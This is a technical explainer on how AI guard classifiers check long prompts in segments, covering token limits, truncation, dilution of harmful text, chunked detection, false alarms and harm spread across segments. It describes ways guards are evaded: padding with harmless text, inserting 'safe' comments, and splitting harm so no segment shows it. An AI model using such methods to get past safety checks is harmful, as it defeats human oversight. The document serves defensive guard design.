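# Checking Long Prompts in Segments, and the Harm That Separate Checks Miss

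## Why long prompts are cut up before a safety check

Companies that deploy AI assistants often put a second, smaller model between the assistant and its users. This guard model is a classifier that reads a prompt or response and returns a safety verdict or risk score, which the application uses to allow the text, block it or send it to a person for review. Many guard models accept much less text at a time than the assistants they're paired with, so developers cut long prompts into segments, run the guard on each one separately and merge the results into a single verdict.

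If one segment contains a whole harmful request, the guard has all the information it needs to recognise the harm. In distributed harm, however, the harm is spread across several segments and no single segment shows it clearly, so a guard can fail to flag any segment of a harmful prompt.

### Tokens, scores and thresholds

Language models process text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* puts a token at about four characters. At that rate, 512 tokens is about 2,000 characters, or most of a printed page, and 100,000 tokens is about 400,000 characters, or a fairly long novel. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once.

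A risk score is a number expressing the guard's confidence that a text contains something harmful. In its moderation guide, OpenAI describes a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, such as harassment or violence, along with a true-or-false flag. A high score means high confidence, not severe harm. In an example on Meta's developer page for its guard *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000.

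Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the application starts treating a text as unsafe. F5's *Prompt Guard*, the documentation for a checker in the company's AI Gateway software, gives a default of 0.5 and a sample configuration with 0.95. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent text. Google Cloud offers three confidence levels instead of a number, and advises against using the most sensitive level for general content because it blocks too much harmless material. According to Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, developers can either declare rules in the request or take the raw scores and set thresholds themselves.

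Two rates measure how well a guard performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a guard that flagged everything would have perfect recall. Developers therefore often fix one rate and report the other. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* fixes the false-positive rate at 1% and reports recall on English prompts from a private Meta test set: 97.5% for the larger version of the guard, 88.7% for the smaller version, and 21.2% for the previous generation. When prompts are checked in segments, developers also need to specify whether each rate is per segment or per prompt. A false-positive rate of 1% per segment is not 1% per prompt, because the guard has many chances to err on a long harmless prompt.

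### A small guard in front of a large model

Google Cloud's guard service, Model Armor, follows the usual arrangement. The application sends the user's prompt to the guard for inspection. If the prompt passes, the large model generates a response, the guard inspects that too, and the user sees what remains. Operators can also run the service in a mode that only logs violations, which Google Cloud recommends as a first step. Model Armor keeps no record of earlier turns in a conversation, so each call must include all the text needed to reach a verdict.

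The guard model is much smaller than the assistant. Prompt Guard 2 has versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Large assistants have billions, and many accept a whole book in one prompt. The guard's job is also much narrower. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to detect text that tries to override a model's instructions, whether the user writes it (a jailbreak) or it appears in a document the model processes (a prompt injection). It does not check whether the request is otherwise harmful. Other guards do that, and they also have length limits.

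### What happens to text over the limit

Both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 have a context window of 512 tokens. For longer prompts, Meta advises developers to split the text into segments and scan them in parallel. Developers are responsible for the splitting, though Meta publishes code to help.

A developer who skips that step may get truncation instead. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, which documents another small detector of prompt injection, includes sample code that sets a maximum length of 512 tokens and turns truncation on. The software then keeps the first 512 tokens and discards the rest before the classifier runs. Anyone who copies the code and submits 100,000 tokens gets a label based on about 0.5 per cent of the prompt. Truncation is arguably the worst way to handle long input, because the label looks the same as one for a prompt that was checked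 in full.

Microsoft's services reject input that exceeds their length limits. In *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, Microsoft lists a default maximum of 10,000 characters for text analysis and tells developers to split longer texts. Prompt Shields, its detector of attacks on language models, accepts a prompt of up to 10,000 characters and up to five documents totaling another 10,000. Longer input produces an error, according to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* page. Both pages describe the preview version of Prompt Shields, but TrueFoundry, a company that routes traffic to such services, gives the same limit in its newer documentation, *Azure Prompt Shield*.

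An error is visible, but its effect on the user's prompt depends on the surrounding software. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* documents how AISIX, a gateway that forwards requests to model providers, uses the Azure service. By default, AISIX blocks a request if the check fails or times out, but an operator can change that setting to let such requests through. AISIX avoids the length error by sending at most 10,000 characters per call and checking every piece, without truncating any text.

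Google Cloud's Model Armor filters for prompt injection and harmful content screen up to 65,536 tokens, according to its quotas page. An older version of the page gave 10,000, so auditors should check the current limit. If a longer prompt yields no match, the filter returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of the "NO_MATCH_FOUND" that a shorter prompt would get. An application that looks only for a match and treats every other result as clean will let the unchecked prompt through. The service handles web links in a way closer to truncation, scanning only the first 256.

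Amazon Web Services (AWS) limits how much text its Bedrock Guardrails can check per second. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024), a repost of an AWS guide, gives a default limit of 25 text units per second, with 1,000 characters in each unit. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) reports an increase to 200 for content filters in two US regions. The method in the 2024 guide cuts input above the limit into segments of 12,000 characters, checks them one after another, and blocks the whole prompt as soon as the guard blocks one segment. This last step is a merging rule, which turns the results for the segments into one verdict on the prompt. The guide also warns that a critical passage could span two segments if the developer does not choose the cuts carefully.

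F5 reduces that danger by overlapping segments, so an attack that straddles the edge of one has a good chance of falling inside the next. Its Prompt Guard processor cuts text into segments of 32 to 512 tokens. By default, the segment length, or window, is 512 tokens, and the distance between the starts of consecutive segments, or stride, is 256, so each segment shares half its length with the next. Operators can change the overlap or set it to zero. A second processor, in F5's *Content Guard*, judges text against 13 categories of harm. It uses segments of 32 to 512,000 characters, 4,096 by default, again with half a segment of overlap. The documentation describes that setting in characters in one sentence and in tokens in the next, so anyone who relies on it should test which unit the software uses. F5 labels both processors experimental and advises against using them in production.

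Some guards have long context windows. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026) lists one of 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's moderation guide states no maximum length for text, and neither does OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). But users in the forum thread *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input* got rate-limit errors on long texts, and one of them resorted to splitting the text. RageAgainstThePixel publishes an unofficial software library for OpenAI's services with a function that also splits long input. It cuts the input into overlapping pieces and stops at the first piece that the guard flags.

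For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, or about 400,000 characters, the documented settings lead to very different outcomes:

| Guard | Documented limit | Result for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 512 tokens | At least 196 segments, which the developer must cut |
| Sample code for the DeBERTa detector (Protect AI) | 512 tokens | A verdict on the first 512 tokens only |
| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | 10,000 characters | An error, or at least 40 calls if the developer splits the text |
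| Model Armor content filters (Google Cloud) | 65,536 tokens | "Skipped", unless the filter finds a match |
| Bedrock content filters (AWS) | 200 text units per second in two regions | 400 text units, or two seconds of quota |
| Mistral Moderation 2 (Mistral AI) | 128,000 tokens | One call for the whole prompt |

### Why the guard stays small

A guard that blocks unsafe prompts has to finish before the assistant starts, so its running time adds to every user's wait. On an A100, a graphics processor common in data centres, Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds per 512-token check for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 19.3 milliseconds for the smaller. Running 196 such checks one after another would take about 18 seconds with the larger model and just under 4 with the smaller. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but needs more hardware at once. Larger guards also need more memory. F5 lists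 a base requirement of 655 megabytes for its Prompt Guard processor and 4 gigabytes for Content Guard, and advises against running Content Guard without a graphics processor.

Commercial services charge by length. The sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, documentation for another gateway, prices Prompt Shields at $0.38 per 1,000 records of 1,000 characters each. At that price, checking a 400,000-character prompt once costs about 15 cents, and more if segments overlap, because the service then processes some text twice. AWS multiplies the count by the number of safeguards. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*, also a repost from AWS, 1,000 characters under three safeguards consume three text units, so the long prompt would consume 1,200. Assistants typically receive the earlier conversation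 again with every new message, so checking the full input each time means paying for the same text at every turn.

Such costs encourage developers to check less. For coding assistants, the AWS guide recommends checking the new user input and the finished code, and leaving out the unchanged history and the intermediate reasoning. This is sensible where the risk lies in one message or one file, but it gives the guard even less text to examine at once.

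Even a guard with a window long enough for the whole prompt can miss harm in it, because recall can fall as the amount of harmless text around a harmful passage grows. For some prompts, though, such a guard may make cutting unnecessary.

### Anna's results and Ben's address

Suppose a clinic uses an assistant to prepare its post. The assistant receives a 100,000-token bundle of letters and mailing instructions and can read it all at once. A guard checks the bundle first, reading 512 tokens at a time. It has the same window as Prompt Guard 2, but its developer trained it to flag breaches of privacy. Prompt Guard 2 itself would be the wrong tool, because nothing in the bundle tries to override the assistant's instructions. Suppose this guard reliably flags an instruction such as "Send Anna's medical results to Ben."

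The bundle contains no such sentence. Around token 8,000 is a note that letter 14 contains Anna's medical results. The bundle has two versions, which differ only in the recipient listed for that letter in the mailing list, around token 71,000. Sending it to Anna is harmless, but the other version lists Ben, who has no right to see her results, so posting it would breach her privacy. Ben is also a patient and gets his own letters from the clinic, so his name on the mailing list is not unusual.

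A guard that truncates the bundle after 512 tokens misses both the note and the mailing list. Checking every segment covers both, but never in the same segment, because they are more than 60,000 tokens apart and the segments overlap by only half a window. Only the assistant sees them together, when it addresses the envelope.

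## Whether to split: what guard models miss in long text

A guard with a long enough window could check the clinic's whole bundle in one call. Whether that is wise depends on how well guards handle long text, and developers have mostly trained and tested them on short text. The most thorough measurements come from *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), which placed short harmful passages in long harmless ones. Most guards missed far more of the harmful passages as the harmless text grew. Splitting the text recovered much of the loss but also raised false alarms, and every harmful passage in the paper's own benchmark was in one place rather than spread across the text.

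### One harmful passage among thousands of words

Chen and colleagues collected about 15,200 short passages, some user prompts and some model responses, from 17 existing safety benchmarks that label each passage safe or unsafe. They padded each passage with text from English Wikipedia until the total reached one of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. They placed the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. They made two versions for each passage, one with random filler and one with filler on a related topic. To keep the filler harmless, they ran several guards over every piece of Wikipedia text and discarded any piece that at least one guard flagged.

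The benchmark has 30,400 inputs, of which 17,600 are unsafe. Fifteen guard configurations judged them, each reading the full input at once. On average, recall on unsafe inputs fell by 50.1 percentage points between the shortest and the longest texts. The share of safe inputs that the guards correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points. Most guards therefore label more inputs "safe" as text gets longer, rather than making more mistakes of both kinds.

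The average hides large differences. These are the recall figures for six of the configurations:

| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict setting) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

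WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard are less than three points apart at 256 words but almost 69 apart at 32,768, so anyone choosing between them on a short-text benchmark would not see how much they differ on long text.

Malformed output explains some of WildGuard's collapse. At the longest length, 39.7% of its outputs did not follow the required format, and the scoring counted each as a wrong answer. Llama Guard 4 produced almost no malformed output, so its losses came from missing harmful content.

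Guards also caught more harmful passages at the edges of a prompt than in the middle, and the gap grew from 6.7 points in 256-word prompts to 30.9 points in 16,384-word prompts. At 32,768 words, recall for passages at the very end dropped sharply too.

### Length or dilution

A long input has more tokens than a short one, and the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of them. Dilution is the loss of detection caused by that smaller share. To separate dilution from the effect of length, Chen and colleagues built a control set in which copies of the harmful passage fill the whole input, so the text gets longer but the harmful share stays the same.

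With harmless filler, recall fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. With repeated harmful passages, it fell from 85.4% to 67.5%. Length alone lowered recall by about 18 points, compared with about 51 for the filled inputs. Dilution therefore seems to cause most of the loss. But repetition also puts harmful text at both edges of the input, where guards catch more, so part of the gap between the two sets may come from the position of the harmful text rather than its share of the input.

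Recall also rose with the harmful share of the prompt. The guards caught 73.7% of cases when the harmful passage made up at least half of the prompt, but 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. In a smaller test on six guards, recall also fell with filler other than Wikipedia text, by 41 points with real conversations, 35 with source code and 33 with Chinese text.

Many assistants look up documents and add them to the user's question before answering, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In an earlier experiment, *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added harmless Wikipedia documents to 6,795 harmful questions and checked whether five guards changed their verdicts. About 11% of verdicts flipped, and 72% of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. One document caused most of the flips, and going from one to ten added few more.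 If dilution explained everything, ten documents should flip many more verdicts than one. The paper concludes that length is unlikely to be the main cause.

Comparing individual guards makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive to the number of documents, and it is also among the guards that lose recall fastest in *LongGuard*. Extra documents had little effect on the two GPT-oss models, and a guard built on the smaller one performs well up to 4,096 words. Ten documents of about 1,000 characters each also make a fairly short prompt compared with those in *LongGuard*. It seems likely that any added document affects a guard slightly, and that dilution becomes the main problem as the text grows.

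The two studies disagree about how the topic of the harmless text affects guards. In *LongGuard*, related filler raised recall by between 1.7 and 4.5 points on average compared with random filler. She et al. found that relevant documents disturbed most guards more than random ones did. Both effects are small and give developers little to act on.

### Very large files at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on its network, asked seven general-purpose language models to classify 100 real scripts that it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive (*Threat report*, 2026). The models flagged 94% of scripts under 100 kilobytes and all of those between 100 and 500 kilobytes, but only 17.6% of those over 3 megabytes. The large files consisted mostly of legitimate software libraries, with a few malicious lines among them. When Cloudflare's researchers also inserted comments claiming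 that the code was safe, the rate for scripts over 3 megabytes dropped to about 12%.

Cloudflare attributes this to both dilution and exhausted context windows, but the two causes can't be separated using its figures. The models' limits ranged from 376 kilobytes to 2.8 megabytes. All 33 scripts in the largest group were therefore too big for every model, and the researchers had to shorten them first. Some of the malicious code may have been in the part they removed. The group between 1 and 3 megabytes, where some models could read some files whole, still had a detection rate of 70%, although it contains only ten scripts. The corpus also has no harmless scripts, so it can't be used to measure the false-positive rate.

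The result does establish that an attacker gains from making a script longer, whichever mechanism is at work. Among other measures, Cloudflare recommends prioritizing functional code over boilerplate and library code when a script has to be shortened. Like splitting, this raises the harmful share of the text being checked, but it does so by removing harmless text rather than dividing the text up.

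### From attention to verdict

The guards in *LongGuard* are language models, which combine information through attention. When a guard processes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. At the last token of the input, the guard scores the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and its verdict is the label with the higher score.

A simplified calculation shows how filler reduces the share of a guard model's attention that goes to harmful text. Suppose a text of 256 tokens contains a harmful passage of 100 tokens, and each harmful token gets ten times the weight of a harmless one. The passage then receives 1,000 parts of attention and the filler 156, so the passage has about 87% of the total. In a text of 32,768 tokens, the filler receives 32,668 parts and the passage's share drops to 3%, even though each harmful token still gets ten times the weight.

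Chen and colleagues measured this in six guards. From the shortest inputs to the longest, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. This drop is smaller than in the simplified case, which ignores, for example, the attention that goes to the guard's own instructions. As attention fell, so did the "unsafe" score's lead over the "safe" score. For several guards, the "safe" score often ended up higher, which makes the verdict "safe". Neither change appeared when copies of the passage filled the input.

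Attention, score and verdict could all be correlated simply because each depends on length. After the effect of length was removed statistically, the correlation across 48 combinations of guard and length was still 0.65 between attention and score, and 0.83 between score and recall. The paper describes this as consistent with a causal chain, not as proof of one.

Two interventions tested the chain more directly, on inputs of 8,192 words and more. One hid parts of the input from the guard. Recall was 47.8% with the full text visible, rose to 70.2% with only the harmful passage visible, and fell to 24.0% with an equal amount of random filler visible instead. So shortening the text helps only if the harmful passage remains. The 24.0% is odd because the guard flagged those inputs while the harmful passage was hidden. Some of the correct verdicts on full texts may not have depended on that passage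 either.

The other intervention changed attention itself. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, which assign their weights separately. The top 5% of heads accounted for between 28% and 52% of all attention to harmful text. When the researchers multiplied the attention that such heads gave to the harmful passage by two, four and eight, recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads did not help. These heads contribute to the verdict, but they are only part of the explanation, since hiding the filler raised recall by 22 points.

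### How chunked detection works

If the harmful share of a text is too small, splitting the text into segments raises that share in at least one segment. In the simplified calculation, a 128-token segment that contains the whole harmful passage has only 28 tokens of filler, and the passage gets about 97% of the attention.

Chen and colleagues call their version chunked detection. It cuts the input into segments of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words with no overlap, runs the guard on each one, and returns "unsafe" if the guard flags any segment. Since the best segment size varies with the guard and the length of the text, they added a routing table. The table has 16 entries for each guard, covering eight lengths for each of two kinds of text (prompt or response). Each entry gives the segment size that worked best on a development set, or indicates that the text should be left whole.

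"Best" here means the highest F1 score, a measure that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are. The complete procedure for a new input is as follows:

1. Run the guard on the whole input. If the verdict is "unsafe", return it and stop.
2. Look up the entry for this guard, length and kind of text.
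3. If the entry says to leave the text whole, return the original verdict of "safe".
4. Otherwise, cut the input at the listed size and run the guard on every segment.
5. Return "unsafe" if any segment is unsafe, and "safe" if none is.

The researchers tested six guards on five sets of long inputs: held-out parts of their own benchmark, two collections of attacks on assistants, and two sets of padded model responses. The average score rose by 21.8 points with a routing table and by 20.4 points with one fixed segment size, so a developer can reasonably start with one size and leave the table for later.

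The benefit of splitting depends heavily on the guard. Two NVIDIA guards, NemotronGuard V2 and V3, each gained about 40 points and Llama Guard 3 gained 26, but Qwen3Guard gained 1.8 and PolyGuard lost 0.1. The last two already did well on these tests when they read the text whole. Qwen3Guard's scores on both sets of responses did not change, presumably because the table left those texts uncut.

Most of YuFeng-XGuard's 22.7-point gain comes from one set of attacks, where recall rose from 10.6% to 100%. Recall was low before splitting because 88% of the guard's outputs were malformed, and shorter segments evidently fixed the format. That fix is useful, but it is not evidence about dilution. On the other four test sets, the guard gained about 6 points on average.

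### False alarms and token costs

The next section works through how false alarms add up across segments. On *LongGuard*'s own benchmark, chunked detection with routing raised the average false-positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. Without routing, the rate depended strongly on the number of segments. The scores below are averages for six guards:

| Words in input | F1, read whole | F1, 128-word segments | False positives, 128-word segments | False positives, 512-word segments |
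|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 17.8% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 4,096 | 59.8 | 79.8 | 35.2% | 22.2% |
| 16,384 | 49.2 | 78.4 | 48.9% | 29.7% |
| 32,768 | 40.2 | 77.4 | 57.7% | 34.9% |

Splitting slightly lowers F1 for 256-word texts, but raises it by 1,024 words, and the gain grows with length. However, F1 overstates how well a guard performs on this benchmark if it flags a lot, because 58% of the inputs are unsafe. A checker that flagged every input would score about 73. At the longest length, checking in 128-word segments scores only a little higher than that, and it flags more than half of the harmless texts.

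Real traffic contains far fewer harmful prompts than that. If one long prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a guard model with a false-positive rate of 29.4% would flag about 294 harmless prompts for each harmful one. No company could send all of those to human reviewers, let alone block them.

The strongest evidence for splitting comes from one of the sets of padded responses. Only a third of its inputs are unsafe, so a guard model cannot score well by flagging indiscriminately. Chunked detection raised F1 on this set from 53.6 to 76.0 and slightly lowered the false-positive rate, from 24.9% to 23.7%.

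Prompt-injection detectors show the same trade-off. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for injections in long contexts, larger segments made most detectors miss more attacks but raise fewer false alarms. No detector had a good balance at any segment size, and the paper concludes that splitting alone is not enough. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) helps to explain why. Its detector scores a document by its most suspicious window. As test emails grew from 20 to 2,000 words, it still ranked those with injections above clean ones almost perfectly, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5, its false-positive rate reached 100% at 2,000 words. The threshold was wrong for long documents, so thresholds that depend on length might also remove some of the false alarms in *LongGuard*, though that paper did not test this.

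Some guards also misjudge a text because it is short. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested injection guards on fragments of ordinary legal contracts, some only two tokens long. Most guards correctly let them through. The first generation of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged many of the shorter fragments, and its flag rate dropped by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. Two others flagged nearly every fragment of about 24 tokens or more. Developers should therefore test a guard on harmless fragments of the segment size they plan to use before adopting it.

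The extra computation is more modest. With routing, chunked detection processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single reading for a 256-word text, and 2.9 times as many for a 32,768-word text. Most of that comes from reading the full text twice, once whole and once in segments. The guard also processes its own instructions again with every segment.

### Ways to keep the input whole

Chen and colleagues also tried a remedy that does not cut the text. Attention-head sharpening makes the heads that pick out harmful text more selective. Ordinarily, a head computes a match score between the current token and each earlier one, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function. Sharpening divides the match scores by a number τ between 0 and 1 before that step:

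weight ∝ exp(score / (τ√d))

Here d is a fixed property of the head. With τ at 0.5, a tenfold preference for a token becomes a hundredfold one. In the simplified example of 32,768 tokens, that would raise the harmful passage's share of attention from 3% to about 23%. The method works without first locating the harm, because the heads already give it more weight.

Sharpening gained 12.6 points on average, compared with 21.8 for chunked detection. It raised the false-positive rate on the main benchmark to 21.9%, while chunked detection raised it to 29.4%, and it lowered the rate on both sets of padded responses. It also used fewer tokens, at most 1.8 times as many as a single reading. Up to about 1,000 words, the best sharpening settings scored slightly higher than chunked detection with any segment size, but at 32,768 words they reached an F1 of only 56, compared with 78 for chunked detection.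 Sharpening also requires access to the guard's internals, so it can't be used with commercial services such as Model Armor.

Another option is to use a guard that handles long text better. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work at Google DeepMind in which they padded requests for help with cyberattacks with code. They used much the same method to make harmless long prompts, which averaged over 900,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the whole prompt, missed 6.1% of the padded attacks. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55.4%, although the two models were less than three percentage points apart on short attacks. The requests were at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code, so finding them may be easier than finding harm in the middle.

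Most of their work concerns probes, which are small classifiers that use the assistant's own internal states. The assistant computes those states anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Accuracy depended heavily on how the probe combined its scores for individual tokens. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of long attacks. One that averaged over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest average missed 3.0%, and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Another, which kept only the highest-scoring tokens, missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts.

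Training on long prompts also helped. One type of probe missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained on short prompts and 1.3% when trained on long ones, though training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. This suggests that guards miss attacks in long text partly because of how developers train them. Splitting is still more practical for a developer who can't retrain the guard.

### Harm that sits in one place

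Each harmful passage in *LongGuard*'s own benchmark is one continuous piece of text. The same is true of one of the two attack collections, which places a harmful instruction inside harmless text. The other collection puts many harmful example exchanges before the final request, so the harm runs through the whole prompt. But each example is harmful by itself, and a guard that detects any of them will flag the prompt, so the 100% recall on this collection after splitting is unsurprising.

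The gains therefore show that splitting recovers harm that a single segment can reveal. They don't show that it catches distributed harm, and the mechanism gives no reason to expect that it would. In the clinic's bundle, shorter segments make the note about letter 14 and the mailing list easier for the guard to read, but the note is still a harmless description of where a letter is, and Ben's name on the list is still unremarkable.

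Sharpening at least keeps both passages in the same check, but it may not help much more. Chen and colleagues chose the heads because they find openly harmful text well. Neither the note nor the list is openly harmful, so nothing about that choice makes the heads likely to attend to either.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. kNNGuard is a detector that compares a language model's internal state on a new prompt with its states on 100 stored examples. Ronchetti measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. He tested it on detecting harmful content and on detecting answers that a source document did not support. The second task requires comparing two parts of the input.

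On harmful content in texts of over 1,000 tokens, kNNGuard scored 0.554. Its score rose to 0.722 when the stored examples were long too, and to 0.828 when Ronchetti also took a reading every 256 tokens and averaged the two highest. On unsupported answers, long examples raised the score from 0.556 to 0.607, but the extra readings lowered it to 0.562. The answer came at the end of the input, so the earlier readings could not be used to tell whether the document supported it.

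The drop from 0.607 to 0.562 is within the margin of error, so the safe conclusion is that the readings didn't help. An unsupported answer is not a safety breach, but it has the same structure as the clinic's problem, because neither part is wrong on its own. Each of Ronchetti's readings also reflected all the text before it, an advantage that a guard judging segments separately doesn't have.

This makes the first step of the routed procedure more important than its authors claim. The procedure starts by running the guard on the whole input so that splitting can't overturn a correct "unsafe" verdict. That pass is also the only time the guard checks the note and the mailing list together. It is a weak safeguard for long prompts, where checking the whole text at once misses most harm, even explicit harm. The clinic's guard can't make this pass because its window is 512 tokens.

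## Choosing the cuts and merging the verdicts

A developer who splits long prompts has to decide where to cut them and how to combine the segment scores into one verdict. These decisions affect each other. More overlap between segments makes a cut less likely to divide a harmful passage, but it also produces more segments, each of which could raise a false alarm.

### Window and stride

Let L be the length of the prompt in tokens, W the window and S the stride. The first segment covers W tokens, which leaves L − W. Each further segment extends the coverage by S tokens, so:

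number of segments = ⌈(L − W) / S⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up. The formula assumes that the prompt is at least as long as the window and that the stride is no longer than the window, since a longer stride would leave gaps.

The longest passage that is sure to fall whole inside one segment is W − S + 1 tokens. The last segment to start at or before the passage's first token starts at most S − 1 tokens earlier, so at least W − S + 1 of that segment's tokens remain from that point. A passage one token longer may not fit in any segment. If it begins S − 1 tokens into a segment, it runs one token past the end, and the next segment starts one token too late to include its beginning.

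Some longer passages still fit by luck. A passage of m tokens, placed at random, fits in one segment with probability (W − m + 1) / S, or with certainty if that number is above 1. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens and a window of 512:

| Stride | Segments | Longest passage sure to fit | Chance that a 300-token passage fits | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (no overlap) | 196 | 1 token | 42% | 100,000 |
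| 256 | 390 | 257 tokens | 83% | About 200,000 |
| 128 | 779 | 385 tokens | 100% | About 400,000 |

Without overlap, the guarantee covers only a single token, because a cut can fall between any two neighbouring tokens. A 100-token passage still has about an 81% chance of falling entirely within one segment. Halving the stride from 512 to 256 doubles the work and adds 256 tokens to the guarantee. Halving it again doubles the work again but adds only 128. A stride of one token would guarantee the full 512 but require 99,489 segments.

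With a stride of 512, the last segment contains only 160 tokens, and a guard may judge such a short segment differently from a full one. Developers can avoid this by starting the last segment earlier, so that it is full length and ends where the prompt ends.

A longer window improves the guarantee without adding segments, provided the guard reads the longer text well. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard from Astroware AI, recommends a stride of half the window. In its example, a window of 4,096 tokens and a stride of 2,048 cover a 10,000-token input in about four passes, which agrees with the formula. The guarantee is then 2,049 tokens. But the guard's training examples were at most 1,200 tokens long, and the report gives no accuracy figures for 4,096-token windows, so a developer would have to test that setting before relying on it.

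Very small windows seem to help little. On the longest texts Chen and colleagues tested, F1 was about the same at every segment size, but 64-word segments caused more than twice as many false alarms as 512-word ones. A sensible starting point is the longest window at which the guard still reliably catches short harmful passages.

### Cutting at messages, documents or functions

Fixed cuts ignore the structure of the text, so they can separate a question from its answer or a function's name from its body. Many prompts already have usable boundaries, such as those between messages in a conversation, documents in search results, or functions in a program. Cutting there keeps each unit whole and lets the software label each segment with its sender or file name.

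If the clinic's developer cuts the bundle at the start of each letter, every passage inside a letter of up to 512 tokens stays whole, whereas half-overlapping windows guarantee this only for passages of up to 257 tokens. But cutting by letter doesn't guarantee that a passage running from one letter into the next stays whole. Letters longer than the window still need fixed cuts. Checking very short letters separately wastes calls, so it makes sense to pack several into one segment and repeat the last letter at the start of the next segment.

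Natural units can also look unfamiliar to a guard. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested prompt-injection detectors on the outputs of software tools used by AI agents, which carry out tasks such as paying a bill. He replayed the correct tool calls from two collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any attacker, so every output was harmless. After a password change, one tool returned only "Password updated." The detector PIGuard gave that message a score of 1.00.

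PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, compared with 9.4% of ordinary text from software documentation, emails and web pages. A detector from Protect AI flagged 30.1% and 3.8%, respectively. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style inputs, flagged none of the AgentDojo outputs. So a false-positive rate measured on ordinary paragraphs is a poor guide to the rate on segments that contain database records or single messages.

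### Repeating shared instructions

A segment from the middle of a prompt usually lacks the instructions at the top. The clinic's guard may receive "Use the address on the mailing list" without the text that says what is to be posted or who asked for it. Developers can repeat the relevant instructions at the start of every segment, but the repeated text takes up part of the window. If it takes 100 of the 512 tokens, 412 remain for the segment's own text. If half of that text overlaps with the next segment, the guard needs 485 segments instead of 390 to cover 100,000 tokens, and the longest passage sure to fit in one segment drops from 257 tokens to 207.

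The guard also has to be able to use the extra text. Only one of the fifteen detectors in Liu's study, Sheltron, can take the user's request as a separate trusted input, and its documentation doesn't describe this use. When Liu added the request, Sheltron's false-positive rate rose from 10.6% to 26.0% on AgentDojo and from 4.4% to 69.7% on τ-bench. At a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, it also caught fewer attacks on both benchmarks.

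Two general-purpose language models did better when Liu gave them the user's request and one tool output and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. They flagged 4.4% and 5.4% of the harmless τ-bench outputs. Liu reports no run without the request, so the request's effect is unclear. Still, Sheltron's result is reason enough to test segments with and without the shared text before adding it to every call.

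Repeating the instructions in every segment can also repeat an error. If the instructions tell the assistant to ignore any commands inside the letters, a prompt injection detector might mistake that instruction for an attack and flag every segment of the bundle.

### False alarms from lost context

Suppose the bundle contains this guidance for staff: "Never act on a request such as: Send Anna's medical results to Ben." A guard that receives the full sentence can detect that it forbids the disclosure. If a segment starts at "Send", the guard receives only an instruction that it is supposed to flag.

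Overlap ensures that some segment contains the full sentence, which is enough for detecting harm. But if a single flagged segment marks the whole prompt as unsafe, a correct verdict on the full sentence does not cancel the false alarm on the fragment. More overlap may even cause more false alarms, since more segments can start in the middle of a quotation.

Guards have trouble with quotation even when they check the whole text at once. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that language models more often misclassified counterspeech as harmful when it contained quotation marks. Counterspeech often repeats a hateful or false claim to rebut it. The study did not split the texts, but putting the claim in one segment and the rebuttal in the next should make the task harder.

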